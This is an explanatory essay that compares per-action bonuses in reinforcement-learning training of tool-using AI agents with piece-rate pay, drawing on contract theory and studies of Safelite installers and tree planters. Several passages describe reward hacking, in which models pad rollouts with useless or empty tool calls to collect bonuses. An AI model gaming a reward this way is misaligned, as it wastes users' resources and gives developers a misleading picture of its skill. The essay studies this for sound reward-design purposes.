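# Per-Action Bonuses in AI Agent Training and the Evidence from Piece-Rate Pay

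## What per-action bonuses and piece rates have in common

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it search the web, run code or crop images while it works on a task. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that scored higher. The score usually depends only on the result. Some developers add a per-action bonus, which raises the score each time the model takes an action they want to see more often, such as searching, zooming into a photograph or launching a second agent to do part of the work. The model gets this bonus regardless of how much the action contributed to the result.

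Firms have long paid workers piece rates, a fixed sum for each unit, much as a per-action bonus rewards an agent for each action. Economists have a theory of their effects and many measurements of them. They describe two problems that also occur in agent training. Volume inflation means doing more of the counted action than the task needs because each one is rewarded. Quality erosion means a fall in the unrewarded quality of each unit when quantity is rewarded.

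### How a model learns from a score

Suppose the task is to find the year in which a minor bridge opened. The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call, an action that uses outside software, in this case a search engine. The program that runs the agent appends the search results to everything written so far, and the model continues from there. It may search again, open a page, or give an answer, which ends the attempt. One complete attempt, with every tool call and the final answer, is a rollout. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defines the aim of training as maximizing the average of R(y), where y is a rollout and R(y) is its reward. The average runs over the training questions and the rollouts that the model tends to produce on them.

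In the simplest case, R(y) is an outcome reward, the part of the score that depends only on whether the model did the task well, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm makes the actions in higher-scoring rollouts more likely and those in lower-scoring rollouts less likely. An outcome reward doesn't show which action led to the success. If the model searched four times and only the second search found the bridge, common methods make all four more likely.

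With a per-action bonus the score becomes

score = outcome reward + (b − c) × n

where n is the number of counted actions, b is the bonus for each and c is whatever the reward charges for each. In most of the published designs that pay a bonus, c is zero or applies only beyond some number of calls.

### Why developers pay for actions

The outcome reward arrives once, at the end, and a weak model seldom gets it. When every attempt at a question fails, the algorithm has nothing to compare, and a useful action that the model never tries cannot become more likely. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a model that operates a desktop computer. The model could click through screenshots or call text tools that do the same work directly. Tools could have helped on 230 of the 309 test tasks, but the model called one on 55. Each training attempt received a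 single reward of +1 or −1 after as many as 50 steps, and none of the outcome-only training runs raised accuracy on tasks outside the training set.

Fan and colleagues then added a bonus for tool calls. Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks on which the model used a tool rose from 0.03 to 0.33, but accuracy on 48 held-out tasks did not rise with it. The calls nearly always ran without an error, but on the harder tools, none of the 23 find-and-replace calls and none of the 16 format conversions did what the task required. The software returned a success message even when the search pattern matched no text. The bonus excluded repeated calls and calls that only read data, so the model was not simply padding its work with those.

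A model that already uses its tools can also stop using them. *ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to inspect images by writing small programs that crop them, enlarge them or read text from them. These programs sometimes fail, which can lead to a wrong answer. With only an outcome reward, the number of tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. The model learned to answer directly, which was safer on average at its current level of skill but ended any chance of getting better with the tools.

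The bonus therefore keeps the model taking an action until the model is good enough for the outcome reward to encourage that action without the bonus. But the same sort of experiment shows that a bonus can also cause overuse. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a version of the training that rewarded every tool call, useful or not, produced very high call rates and many redundant actions.

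### Piece rates, time rates and quotas

A piece rate is pay per unit produced. A time rate is pay per hour or month, regardless of output. A quota is a required amount of output, with a reward for reaching it or a penalty for missing it. Producing one more unit earns a worker the same amount each time under a piece rate, and nothing, at least not directly, under a time rate. Under a quota, one more unit is worth a great deal to a worker who is one unit short and nothing to a worker who has already met the quota.

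Rewards for tool use can also work like piece rates or quotas. A fixed bonus for every search is a piece rate. A bonus that a rollout earns once, for using a tool at all, is a quota of one, which can still encourage a useless first call but not a second. Two papers describe conditional versions of this bonus, which the model receives only if its final answer is also correct. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), the share of rollouts with at least one call rose from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent, but performance improved only marginally. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a similar bonus of 0.1 increased both the benefit and the harm from calling the tool.

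Piece rates and per-action bonuses differ, however, in what they reward. A factory piece is normally something the firm can sell, so a worker who makes more pieces makes more of what the firm wants, even if each is a little worse. A search is useful only as an input, so a per-action bonus is more like paying a surveyor for each measurement taken than for each plot surveyed. The outcome reward is closer to a well-run piece rate, which pays only for pieces that pass inspection. Evidence on ordinary piece rates therefore probably understates the risk of a per-action bonus, because extra pieces have at least some value to the factory, while extra searches may add nothing to the rollout.

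### When a useless call pays

A tool call that changes nothing else in the rollout changes the score by b − c, the bonus for the call minus the penalty for it. Such a call raises the score whenever b exceeds c, regardless of the task's difficulty, the size of the outcome reward or the model's skill. If there is no penalty for calls, even a bonus of 0.001 means that every useless call raises the score slightly.

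Matters get worse when the padding does harm, for example because the model uses up its allowance of calls before it has an answer. Let T be the largest number of calls that a rollout may contain and R the outcome reward for success. A rollout that makes T useless calls and fails earns T × b. One that makes a single useful call and succeeds earns R + b. The padded failure wins when

(T − 1) × b > R.

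If b = 0.05, T = 30, R = 1 and c = 0, the left side is 29 × 0.05 = 1.45, which is more than 1.

| Rollout | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, right answer | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 30 calls, wrong answer | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30 calls, right answer | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |

A bonus of one twentieth of the prize therefore adds up to one and a half prizes for a rollout that collects it thirty times. The break-even bonus is 1/29, or about 0.034. A penalty of c per call changes the condition to (T − 1) × (b − c) > R. With c = 0.02, the left side drops to 0.87, below R = 1, so the honest success scores higher again, although each useless call still earns 0.03.

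That comparison assumes that the model always succeeds with one good call, but early in training success is far from certain. If short rollouts succeed with probability p and padded ones never do, padding earns more on average when (T − 1) × b > p × R. At p = 0.05, any bonus above about 0.0017 is enough. The bonus is therefore strongest relative to the outcome reward early in training, when developers have the most reason to use it.

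Capping the bonus solves part of the problem. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a reward of 0.1 for each valid tool-call turn, capped at 1 to prevent meaningless repeated calls, alongside an outcome reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. If the two rewards are simply added, a failure with ten useless calls scores 0 and a success with one call scores 1.1, so padding can't make up for a wrong answer. But a success with ten calls scores 2, so an agent that is going to succeed anyway still has an incentive to add calls until it reaches ten. Giving the bonus only for correct answers also stops padding from making up for a wrong one, but it still rewards extra calls that don't harm the answer.

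The same arithmetic applies to rewards that are not called per-action bonuses. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes a reward for matching a list of calls that the task requires. Extra calls raise the chance of a match, and this reward does not penalise them, so it favours long rollouts. The training therefore adds a penalty for calls beyond the required number.

### What economists worked out about paying for one task among several

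The arithmetic above assumes that a call is either useful or useless. Real work can be more or less useful, and the person or model doing it decides how much care to give each part. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) give the standard treatment of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They began by asking why most employees draw a fixed wage, when the theory of the time implied that firms should tie pay to results wherever they could measure them.

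In their model, a worker chooses how much effort (t₁, t₂ and so on) to put into each of several tasks. The employer gets a benefit B that depends on all the efforts, but sees only a noisy signal of some and no signal of others. Pay is linear in the signals, with a fixed sum plus a rate α for each task, paid per unit of that task's signal. The worker cares about expected pay minus the personal cost of the effort, C, and minus a risk premium, because noise in the signals makes pay uncertain. The worker raises effort on each task until the cost of one more unit equals the rate for that task.

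What happens to the unpaid task depends on how the two interact in the worker's cost. They are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, as when both compete for the same hours. They are complements if it makes the other cheaper. Suppose that the employer can measure task 1 and cannot measure task 2 at all, and that the worker does some of task 2 anyway. For a worker who does not mind risk, the best rate for task 1 is

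α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more of tasks 1 and 2 is worth to the employer. C₁₂ measures how much effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other, and C₂₂ measures how fast the marginal cost of task 2 rises with effort on task 2. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the best rate for task 1 is 0.5, half of what the task is worth. If the ratio is −0.5, so that effort on one task lowers the marginal cost of the other, the best rate is 1.5. Paying for a measurable task can therefore encourage or discourage an unmeasurable one, depending on the sign of C₁₂.

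Holmstrom and Milgrom give examples from schools and workshops. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may neglect curiosity and clear writing in favour of whatever the test covers. Where quality is hard to measure, piece rates may lead workers to "increase the volume of output at the expense of quality". If the firm checks the quality of the goods, workers may neglect something else, such as the upkeep of shared machines.

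They give the example of a builder remodeling a home. The owner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes for the builder, that a job with no unmeasured effort is worth nothing to the owner, and that the builder enjoys work up to a point and will do that much without any incentive. The best contract is then a fixed fee with no reward for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. Any reward for punctuality, however small, would lead the builder to put all their effort into it. With a fixed fee, the builder does a moderate amount of work, is indifferent about how to divide it, and so is willing to divide it as the owner asks.

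The result depends on extreme assumptions, including perfect substitution, which makes a tiny bonus as damaging as a large one. Still, it isolates the mechanism, and it is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's observation that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing and usually come with careful monitoring of quality. They also point out that an employer can encourage a task without paying for it, by weakening the incentives for competing tasks or by restricting those tasks. A limit on the number of tool calls is a restriction of this kind.

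Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, argues that when pay depends on something other than the employer's real objective, the contract generally won't produce the best behaviour, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. How good the contract can be depends on how closely the measure is correlated with the objective. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the error in Baker's model as workers making an effort on the wrong occasions. A flat bonus per search is the same for a question about last week's news, where a search is worth a lot, as for a sum in mental arithmetic, where it is worth nothing.

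Mao and colleagues compared two bonuses for tool use. One version of their training gave a flat bonus of 0.2 on every question the model answered correctly with at least one tool call and no execution error. The other gave 0.5 on questions where the tools had clearly helped the model, 0.2 where the evidence of help was weaker, and nothing on ordinary questions. The model trained with the flat bonus scored lower on all nine benchmarks, even though it had to answer correctly to earn the bonus. On a Chinese-language test of real-world images, it scored 50.6, compared with 68.7 for the model trained with the targeted bonus and 57.4 for the original model before any of this training. It also produced more empty operations, such as displaying the unaltered image again or rotating it for no reason. The two versions differ in the size of the bonus as well as in where it applies, so the 18-point gap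 can't be attributed to targeting alone.

### From contracts to reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) brought this literature to AI. The paper argues that a reward function resembles an employment contract, and that contracts are always incomplete. Their drafters cannot foresee every circumstance, cannot practically write down all those they do foresee, and cannot enforce terms about things that no court can verify. Reward designers face the same limits. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, and that the useful question is how to design well despite them.

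"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model to a self-driving car. A designer can reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but making room for other drivers is much harder to score. The paper argues that the designer may therefore do better with a weak reward for quick arrival, even though it is easy to measure, and in some cases should leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. For an agent with a search tool, this is an argument for a small bonus per search or none.

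Economists' classic solution to workers neglecting unrewarded tasks is to sell the firm to the worker, since an owner who keeps all the proceeds has no reason to neglect anything that affects them. The counterpart in AI would be a reward that reflects everything the designer values. An outcome reward is a small step in this direction because it rewards the finished answer and leaves the model to learn how many searches an answer needs.

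Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turned the analogy into a formal model and drew a much stronger conclusion from it, namely that distortion is inevitable in any optimized AI agent and grows as agents acquire tools. Their model supposes that the quality of work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide. Each dimension i has a true value wᵢ. The agent acts as if it had a different set of values, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

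- for a dimension that the evaluation covers, λ × rᵢ + (1 − λ) × wᵢ
- for a dimension that it does not cover, (1 − λ) × wᵢ

Here rᵢ is the weight of that dimension in the reward. The alignment gap λ ranges from 0, where the agent would optimize only for what the designer values, to 1, where it would optimize only for the score.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two dimensions, how much it searches and how carefully it reads what it finds. The reward counts only the searching, but both dimensions have equal value (w = 1). The quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, so returns diminish. The ideal split is 5 and 5, with a total value of 2 × √5, or about 4.47.

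If λ = 0.5 and the reward weight on searching is 1, the effective weights are 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for searching and 0.5 for reading. Because value grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, which is 4 to 1. It spends 8 units on searching and 2 on reading, which gives a value of √8 + √2 = 4.24 and a loss of about 5 per cent. If the reward weight is 3, the effective weights are 2 and 0.5, the ratio is 16 to 1, and the loss is about 14 per cent.

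| Reward weight on searching | Effort on searching | Effort on reading | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 2% |
| 1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| 3 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 14% |
| without limit | 10.0 | 0.0 | 29% |

The second row does not fit one of Wang and Huang's corollaries, that a measured dimension gets too little effort when its weight in the reward is below its true value. Searching has a reward weight of 0.5, which is below its true value, yet it receives 6.9 units of effort where 5 would be best. Effort depends on a dimension's weight relative to the others, and reading has no weight in the reward. A developer therefore cannot make a bonus harmless just by keeping it below the true value of the action.

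The last row has a different flaw, in that it understates the loss when an agent never reads what it finds. The model puts that loss at only 29 per cent of the value because it adds the two qualities together. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's story of the builder, by contrast, a job without the unmeasured effort is worthless. If value were the product of the two square roots, the splits for reward weights of 1 and 3 would lose 20 and 53 per cent. Multiplying makes more sense for a research agent, since unread search results do not answer the question.

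### Is the distortion unavoidable?

Wang and Huang's central proposition is that the agent will divide its effort differently from the ideal, giving too little to the uncovered dimensions. Given the assumptions, the argument is sound in the ordinary case where every dimension receives some effort. It does not establish how large the difference is, and a distortion of 0.1 per cent would satisfy the proposition. Its practical importance therefore depends on the assumptions, some of which fit tool-using agents badly.

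The fixed budget is the first assumption to check. If an agent has 10 units and uses 8 on searching, it has 2 left for reading. A model in training also has limits, such as on rollout length or the number of calls, but it often stays well within them. It can then make ten pointless searches and still read the useful result with full care. The extra searches waste time and money but don't change the answer, so there is volume inflation without quality erosion. The two problems occur together only when the limits bind or when useless results crowd the model's context and confuse it.

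The model also assumes that effort on one dimension does not affect another. Searching and reading don't fit this assumption, because the agent has nothing to read until it has searched. Wang and Huang acknowledge that such links weaken the distortion, but they hold that it persists as long as some uncovered dimension is imperfectly tied to the covered ones. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the bonus should even be larger than the direct value of the action if the complements are strong enough.

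A single score is enough to evaluate a whole rollout if it reflects the true value of every dimension of quality, which is Baker's point about the fit between measure and objective. Wang and Huang treat each measured item as one dimension. They answer the objection that a single grader could judge the whole rollout by saying that a single score is one dimension of feedback and leaves all the others uncontrolled. This confuses the number of scores with their content. If the grader's score rises with each dimension in exact proportion to its true value, then in their notation r equals w everywhere, the effective weights equal the true ones, and the agent chooses the ideal split. No real grader is perfect, so some distortion will remain. The amount depends on how wrong the grader is, which we can't tell from the number of scores it gives.

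The claim about tools is that each one adds at least one dimension of quality (did the agent use it correctly?) and that many pairs of tools add another (did the agent pass the output of one properly to the other?). If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 30 tools give 465. An evaluation team that covers two dimensions per tool would cover 36 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 13 per cent with 30. These percentages are right if interactions do multiply like this and evaluators have to cover them one at a time.

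Distortion does not necessarily grow as coverage falls. Wang and Huang say that this growth follows from the central proposition, but the proposition contains no such result, and the square-root example is a counterexample. With an alignment gap of 0.5 and a reward weight of 1, covering one dimension out of two loses 5.1 per cent of the value. Covering one out of a hundred loses only 0.5 per cent, because the reward directly affects just that dimension and the agent divides its effort among the other ninety-nine in the right proportions. The loss in this example is greatest, at 5.7 per cent, when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions.

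The claim holds if the reward weight on the single measured dimension instead equals the value of all the dimensions together, which is 2 in the small case and 100 in the large one. The loss then rises from 11 per cent in the small case to 80 per cent in the large one. Whether more tools make matters worse therefore depends on how much weight the reward gives to the few things it measures. A bonus on one of thirty tools may do little damage if it is modest, but may ruin the work if it is large enough to dominate the score.

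### Where workers and models differ

Workers get tired, so each further hour is harder than the last, and even a piece rate with no cap leads to limited output. In the economists' model, as restated in *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024), the worker maximizes expected pay minus the burden of effort, which rises more and more steeply as effort increases. Without that burden, the best response to any positive rate is to do as much as the rules permit. A model in training is in that position unless its reward includes a deduction for actions. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) notes that under outcome rewards, a needless tool call brings no penalty as long as the final answer is right. The developer and the user bear the search fees, electricity and waiting time, which the score leaves out. Developers can add a deduction, as Mao and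 colleagues did by subtracting 0.05 for each call beyond the sixth.

Workers also dislike risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this is one reason to keep piece rates low, because the employer has to compensate people for uncertain pay. Training algorithms optimize the average score, so this reason does not apply to them. The case against paying for the wrong thing does not depend on risk aversion, since neither Baker's result nor the story of the builder assumes it.

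A change in a firm's pay scheme changes who applies and who leaves, and some of a piece rate's effect on the firm's output comes from this sorting. Training a single model involves no such sorting, so when its behaviour shifts under a new reward, the whole shift is a response to the reward. This makes the AI cases cleaner experiments, but it also makes firm-wide figures an unreliable guide to them.

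People may care about the work itself, or about what others think of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path and the reward does not cover vases, the robot will knock it over. A human mover paid by the box walks around the vase, because law, custom, reputation and shame fill the gaps in the contract. Language models start reinforcement learning with something comparable, namely habits from earlier training on human writing and demonstrations. Wang and Huang's term (1 − λ) × w could represent these habits. But they hold λ fixed, while reinforcement learning changes what λ describes, and can do so faster than a wage usually changes a person's tastes. The model in *ToolVision* was deliberately taught to use tools before reinforcement learning, and the outcome reward completely erased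 that habit.

The economists' favourite remedy, a fixed wage, does not translate well to agent training either. It works in the builder's case because people will do a fair amount of good work for it and follow instructions while they do. But if every rollout gets the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for reinforcing one over another, and the model learns nothing. The nearest equivalent is to drop the per-action term and keep the outcome reward, which brings back the problem of the action that the model never tries.

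Workers and models discover loopholes differently. A worker can see how to exploit a new piece rate as soon as they hear about it. The algorithms described here reinforce only what the model has done in some rollout, so making thirty useless calls will not become a habit until the model has happened to try something similar. The inequality (T − 1) × b > R therefore identifies a risk but does not predict whether or when this will happen in a given training run. However, the bonus rewards each additional call, so the model can develop the habit gradually. A rollout with three calls outscores one with two, and so on up to the limit.

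Finally, the employer in the multitask model cannot see what the worker does, whereas a developer has a complete record of every call and every word of the model's output. The record doesn't show whether a call made any difference, but the developer can test that by having the model attempt the same question many times with no memory of earlier attempts, which no employer can do with a worker. Before the reinforcement learning began, Mao and colleagues had the model attempt each question sixteen times with its tools switched off. If it succeeded at most eight times, they gave it eight more attempts with the tools available. A question earned the full bonus weight only if at least two of those eight attempts succeeded with a tool and no more than one succeeded without.

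## Safelite and Lincoln Electric: piece rates with faults charged to the worker

An employer can sometimes trace a faulty piece to the worker who made it and make that worker bear the cost, even though it cannot rerun the worker's day to see which actions mattered. Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, did this when it moved its installers from hourly pay to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used the company's records to measure the effect of the change on output.

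### More windows per day

*Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000) reports that the company's new tracking system showed installers averaged only 2.5 windows a day under hourly pay, although fitting one generally took less than an hour. Some installers were not trying very hard. But the warehouse also supplied the wrong part for between 10 and 20 per cent of jobs, and some dispatchers shared the work out equally instead of sending more of it to the fastest installers.

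The new plan paid about $20 per window and guaranteed about $11 an hour to anyone whose piece-rate earnings for the week came to less. Managers first proposed lowering the guarantee by about 30 per cent after twelve weeks, which many installers saw as a pay cut. In the plan that Lazear studied, the guarantee stayed close to the old wage, and many installers relied on it. An installer who was far below the guarantee for the week earned nothing extra for one more window, so the plan gave slow workers a weaker incentive than fast ones.

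Lazear had monthly data on 3,707 installers over 19 months. Safelite introduced the plan gradually, so most of them worked under both systems. Average output was 2.69 windows per eight-hour day on hourly pay and 3.23 on piece rates, or 20 per cent more. This comparison ignores the weather and the season, which affect how many windows break. Lazear therefore estimated the effect of the plan on the logarithm of daily output, allowing for the month and year, and got a coefficient of 0.36. When he also compared each installer only with themselves, the coefficient fell to 0.20.

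The paper describes these as gains of 36 and 20 per cent, which is a common approximation. The exact gains are 43 per cent (e^0.36 − 1) for the whole company and 22 per cent (e^0.20 − 1) for the same person. This is why other accounts of Safelite often give 44 per cent.

On the logarithmic scale, five ninths of the gain came from the same people fitting more windows. Much of the rest came from changes in who worked there, although Lazear attributes some of it to the order in which Safelite introduced the plan. Turnover rose overall, but the most productive installers became less likely to leave relative to the others. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 per cent because people who took a lot of it left and people who took little joined; the same person took about as much as before. Piecework in general tends to attract more productive workers, who expect to earn more from it, according to IZA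 World of Labor's *The rise and fall of piecework*. The smaller Safelite figure, which excludes the effect of who joined and left, is the one to compare with a change in a model's behaviour.

The gain lasted after the novelty wore off. In another estimate, the coefficient was 0.29 at the switch and rose by 0.26 over the following year, though some of that rise probably reflects slow workers leaving. A given installer's pay rose by 9.6 per cent, about half as much as their output. The average labour cost per window was $35.23 under piece rates and $44.48 under hourly pay, but part of this difference arose because Safelite started the plan in areas where wages were low.

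Safelite is mainly a case about quality erosion, because its installers had little opportunity for volume inflation. They could fit windows faster, but customers reported the damage, a call centre booked the jobs and a dispatcher assigned them, so nearly every extra window was one that a customer had asked for. An agent with a bonus for each search, by contrast, decides how many searches to make. The plan did include small payments for items that installers could persuade customers to buy, such as $1 for a set of wipers, but neither paper examines whether installers sold wipers to people who did not need them.

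### Who paid for a broken windshield

A badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon afterwards, and Safelite's computer system recorded who had installed it. Lazear describes two ways the company dealt with such faults. In one, the installer had to fit a new windshield in their own time and pay for the glass before getting any more paid jobs. In the other, the shop assigned the repair at random to one of its workers, who did it unpaid. The workers knew who had done the original job, and they pressed colleagues who caused too many repairs to improve or resign.

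Whether hurrying pays depends on the amounts involved. In an invented example, an installer earns $20 for a one-hour job, can save ten minutes by hurrying, and has enough other jobs to fill the time. The ten minutes are worth $3.33. If a fault costs the installer $100 for the glass and an unpaid hour worth $20, the total is $120. Hurrying pays only if it raises the chance of a fault by less than 3.33/120, or about 2.8 percentage points.

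| What the installer faces | Expected cost of a fault | Hurrying pays if the risk rises by less than |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid repair and glass, every fault traced | $120 | 2.8 points |
| Unpaid repair and glass, half of faults traced | $60 | 5.6 points |
| Unpaid repair only, every fault traced | $20 | 17 points |
| Unpaid repair given at random to one of five workers | $4 | 83 points |

Unpaid rework alone is a weak penalty in this example, because the installer loses only an hour while the company loses the glass. The random assignment is weaker still, and without pressure from colleagues it would hardly discourage carelessness. Charging for both labour and glass makes the installer bear most of the company's loss, which is why Lazear calls it an efficient solution. The charge still doesn't cover the customer's irritation or the chance that they will go elsewhere next time.

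### Counting trees in British Columbia

Tree planters can inflate their count more easily than windshield installers can. In British Columbia, firms that replant logged land pay most of their planters by the tree. Paarsch and Shearer (2000), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects*, studied the payroll records of one such firm. Their working paper of the same title (Paarsch and Shearer, 1996) describes the simplest way firms measure output, which is to subtract the seedlings a planter brings back in the evening from the number issued that morning. A planter can therefore raise the count by throwing seedlings away, much as an agent can raise its search count by running searches whose results it never uses.

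Planters can also do the work badly. A seedling needs a suitable spot, enough distance from its neighbours and a hole deep enough for its roots, and it must stand upright in firmly packed soil. The government or the logging company inspects the planting and can fine the firm for poor work. The firm may also lose future contracts. Most firms employ about one monitor for every ten planters and fine the planters for poor work.

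The working paper includes a model of when a planter would cheat. Let s be the number of trees that a unit of effort puts properly in the ground, which is high on flat, clear land and low on steep or rocky land. Let k measure how costly effort is to the planter, p the chance that inspectors detect bad planting, and f the severity of the planter's fine. The fine rises with the square of the number of bad trees. Throwing trees away takes no effort. At a piece rate of r per tree, the planter's gain from extra trees, after effort or expected fines, is

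- r²s² / (2k) from planting them well
- r² / (4pf) from planting them badly.

The planter cheats when the second gain is larger, that is, when s is below √(k / (2pf)). The piece rate r appears in both gains and cancels out, so in this model lowering the rate doesn't change whether the planter cheats, but it does reduce how much. A planter who cheats plants r / (2pf) trees badly, so halving the rate halves that number, and halving the chance of detection doubles it. The rate would not cancel if the planter also received a payment for trees that survived, just as an agent receives an outcome reward for a right answer.

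According to the model, firms should avoid piece rates on difficult ground, where cheating is most tempting, which makes the effect of piece rates harder to estimate. The 1996 paper covers 17 planters and 983 days of individual work. The planters averaged 977 trees a day on piece rates and 614 on fixed wages, partly because the fixed-wage land was harder to plant. The published study estimates that the incentive itself raised output by 22.6 per cent, within a range of 8.8 to 60.4 per cent. The working paper had attributed only 9.1 per cent of piece-rate output to incentives, so the result is sensitive to the modelling.

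Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided the problem with an experiment. A planting firm chose nine men at random and had each work under both pay systems on the same kinds of ground. It divided each of three areas of land into a piece-rate part and a fixed-wage part, and kept the working day the same length. The planters did not know about the experiment. The firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

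Over 120 days of individual work, the men planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. Allowing for differences between the areas, Shearer estimates the gain at about 20 per cent. It ranged from 8 per cent on one area to 31 per cent on another, and individual planters gained between 15 and 407 trees a day. Since the same men worked under both systems, none of the gain came from sorting. The result is close to Lazear's estimate of 0.20 for the same installer, even though the work and the method were quite different.

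### The fear of rate cuts

Workers hold back output when they expect the firm to cut the rate, and charging them for faults does not stop this. Suppose a machinist makes ten parts an hour at 10 cents each and earns $1. The machinist could work harder, make fifteen and earn $1.50. If the firm then decides that the job is easier than it had thought and cuts the rate to 6.7 cents, the machinist has to make fifteen parts an hour to earn the original dollar. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

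The sociologist Donald Roy worked as a drill operator in a machine shop during the 1940s and described the operators' behavior in *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952). On well-paid jobs, they stopped at an informal ceiling because they believed that higher earnings would lead the company to cut the piece rate. On badly paid jobs, where they had little hope of earning much more than their guaranteed hourly wage, they slowed down and settled for that wage. Roy's account comes from one participant in one shop, but it explains in detail how workers on a piece rate can end up producing less than they are able to.

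Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, measured a version of this among tree planters. Normally, the manager inspected the land and fixed a rate before planting began. In the experiment, the manager started the planters at 16 cents a tree and told them the rate would go up if their output in the first two or three days was lower than on a similar area planted earlier. This gave the planters a reason to make the land look difficult. After allowing for the weather, the study found that they planted 19 per cent fewer trees than when the firm had committed to a rate.

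The reduction was about 15 per cent on a small area the planters expected to finish in five days and 40 per cent on a larger one scheduled for ten. A longer job gave them more time to benefit from a higher rate, so moving workers frequently between jobs may weaken the ratchet effect. However, the larger area also had a smaller crew, eight planters compared with fifteen, which may have made it easier to agree to work slowly.

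Some indirect evidence also suggests that long-serving workers are right to expect rate cuts. *Methods of Pay and Earnings* used American survey data from 1988 to 1990 and found that piece-rate workers earned more than others, but that this advantage shrank the longer they stayed with an employer. Falling rates are one possible explanation.

The training algorithms described so far have no counterpart to this fear, because they do not account for how a high count now might affect later rewards. A developer can therefore reduce a per-action bonus gradually during training, which researchers call annealing, without causing the model to hold back beforehand. If a factory manager reduced a piece rate in the same way, workers would learn to hide how fast they could work.

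### Lincoln Electric's package

Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio, combined piece rates with safeguards against careless work and the ratchet effect. Norman Berg and Norman Fast described the system in a Harvard Business School case, *The Lincoln Electric Company* (1975). The company promised not to cut a rate just because workers earned a lot under it, and it retimed a job only when the method or equipment changed. It traced defects to the worker responsible, who repaired them without pay.

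Lincoln also paid a large annual bonus out of its profits. Each worker's share depended on a merit rating, in which supervisors considered quality and cooperation as well as output. Under a piece rate alone, workers earn nothing for time spent helping a colleague. The rating gave them a reason to help, and it discouraged them from neglecting unmeasured tasks, the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. It relied on supervisors who knew the work well enough to judge it. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be a grader that reads the whole rollout and scores how well the agent used its tools.

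The promise on rates also cost the company money, since it could not lower a rate it had set too high until the job itself changed. Workers could believe the promise because the company kept it for many years. A firm that cut one generous rate would save a little money on that job but risk bringing back, throughout the factory, the behaviour Roy observed.

Lincoln ran into trouble when it expanded rapidly abroad in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Donald Hastings, who became chief executive in 1992, later wrote about it in *Lincoln Electric's Harsh Lessons from International Expansion* (1999). The company had assumed that its pay system would work in the businesses it acquired, but many European managers and workers disliked piecework. The foreign operations lost so much money that the whole company made a loss in 1992 and 1993, and it closed several of the plants. This is weak evidence about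 piece rates in particular, because Lincoln had also bought too much too quickly, had few executives with foreign experience and expanded into a recession. But it suggests that the promise and the merit rating depended on trust that Lincoln had built up in Cleveland and could not get by buying factories elsewhere.

### Which studies measured quality

The output gains in these cases are well established, but there is much less evidence that quality held up, because several of the studies describe a safeguard without reporting how many faults occurred. Two further studies did measure quality. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (Heywood, Siebert and Wei, 2013) summarizes an experiment by Shi (2010), who randomly assigned tree thinners to an hourly wage or a piece rate. The piece-rate workers had to redo any sampled trees that fell below the standard, and they produced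 more with no loss of quality. *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, by Hejazi, Silverman and Perekoppi, compares technicians on the two kinds of pay at a large home-services company.

| Study | Work | Evidence on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Lazear | Fitting car windows | Describes the charge for faults but gives no fault rates |
| Paarsch and Shearer | Planting trees | Conclude that part of the extra output came from lower quality |
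| Shearer | Planting trees | One sentence reporting no differences, without figures |
| Shi | Thinning trees | Measured, with no decline |
| Hejazi and colleagues | Home services | Measured, with similar defect rates but less satisfied customers |

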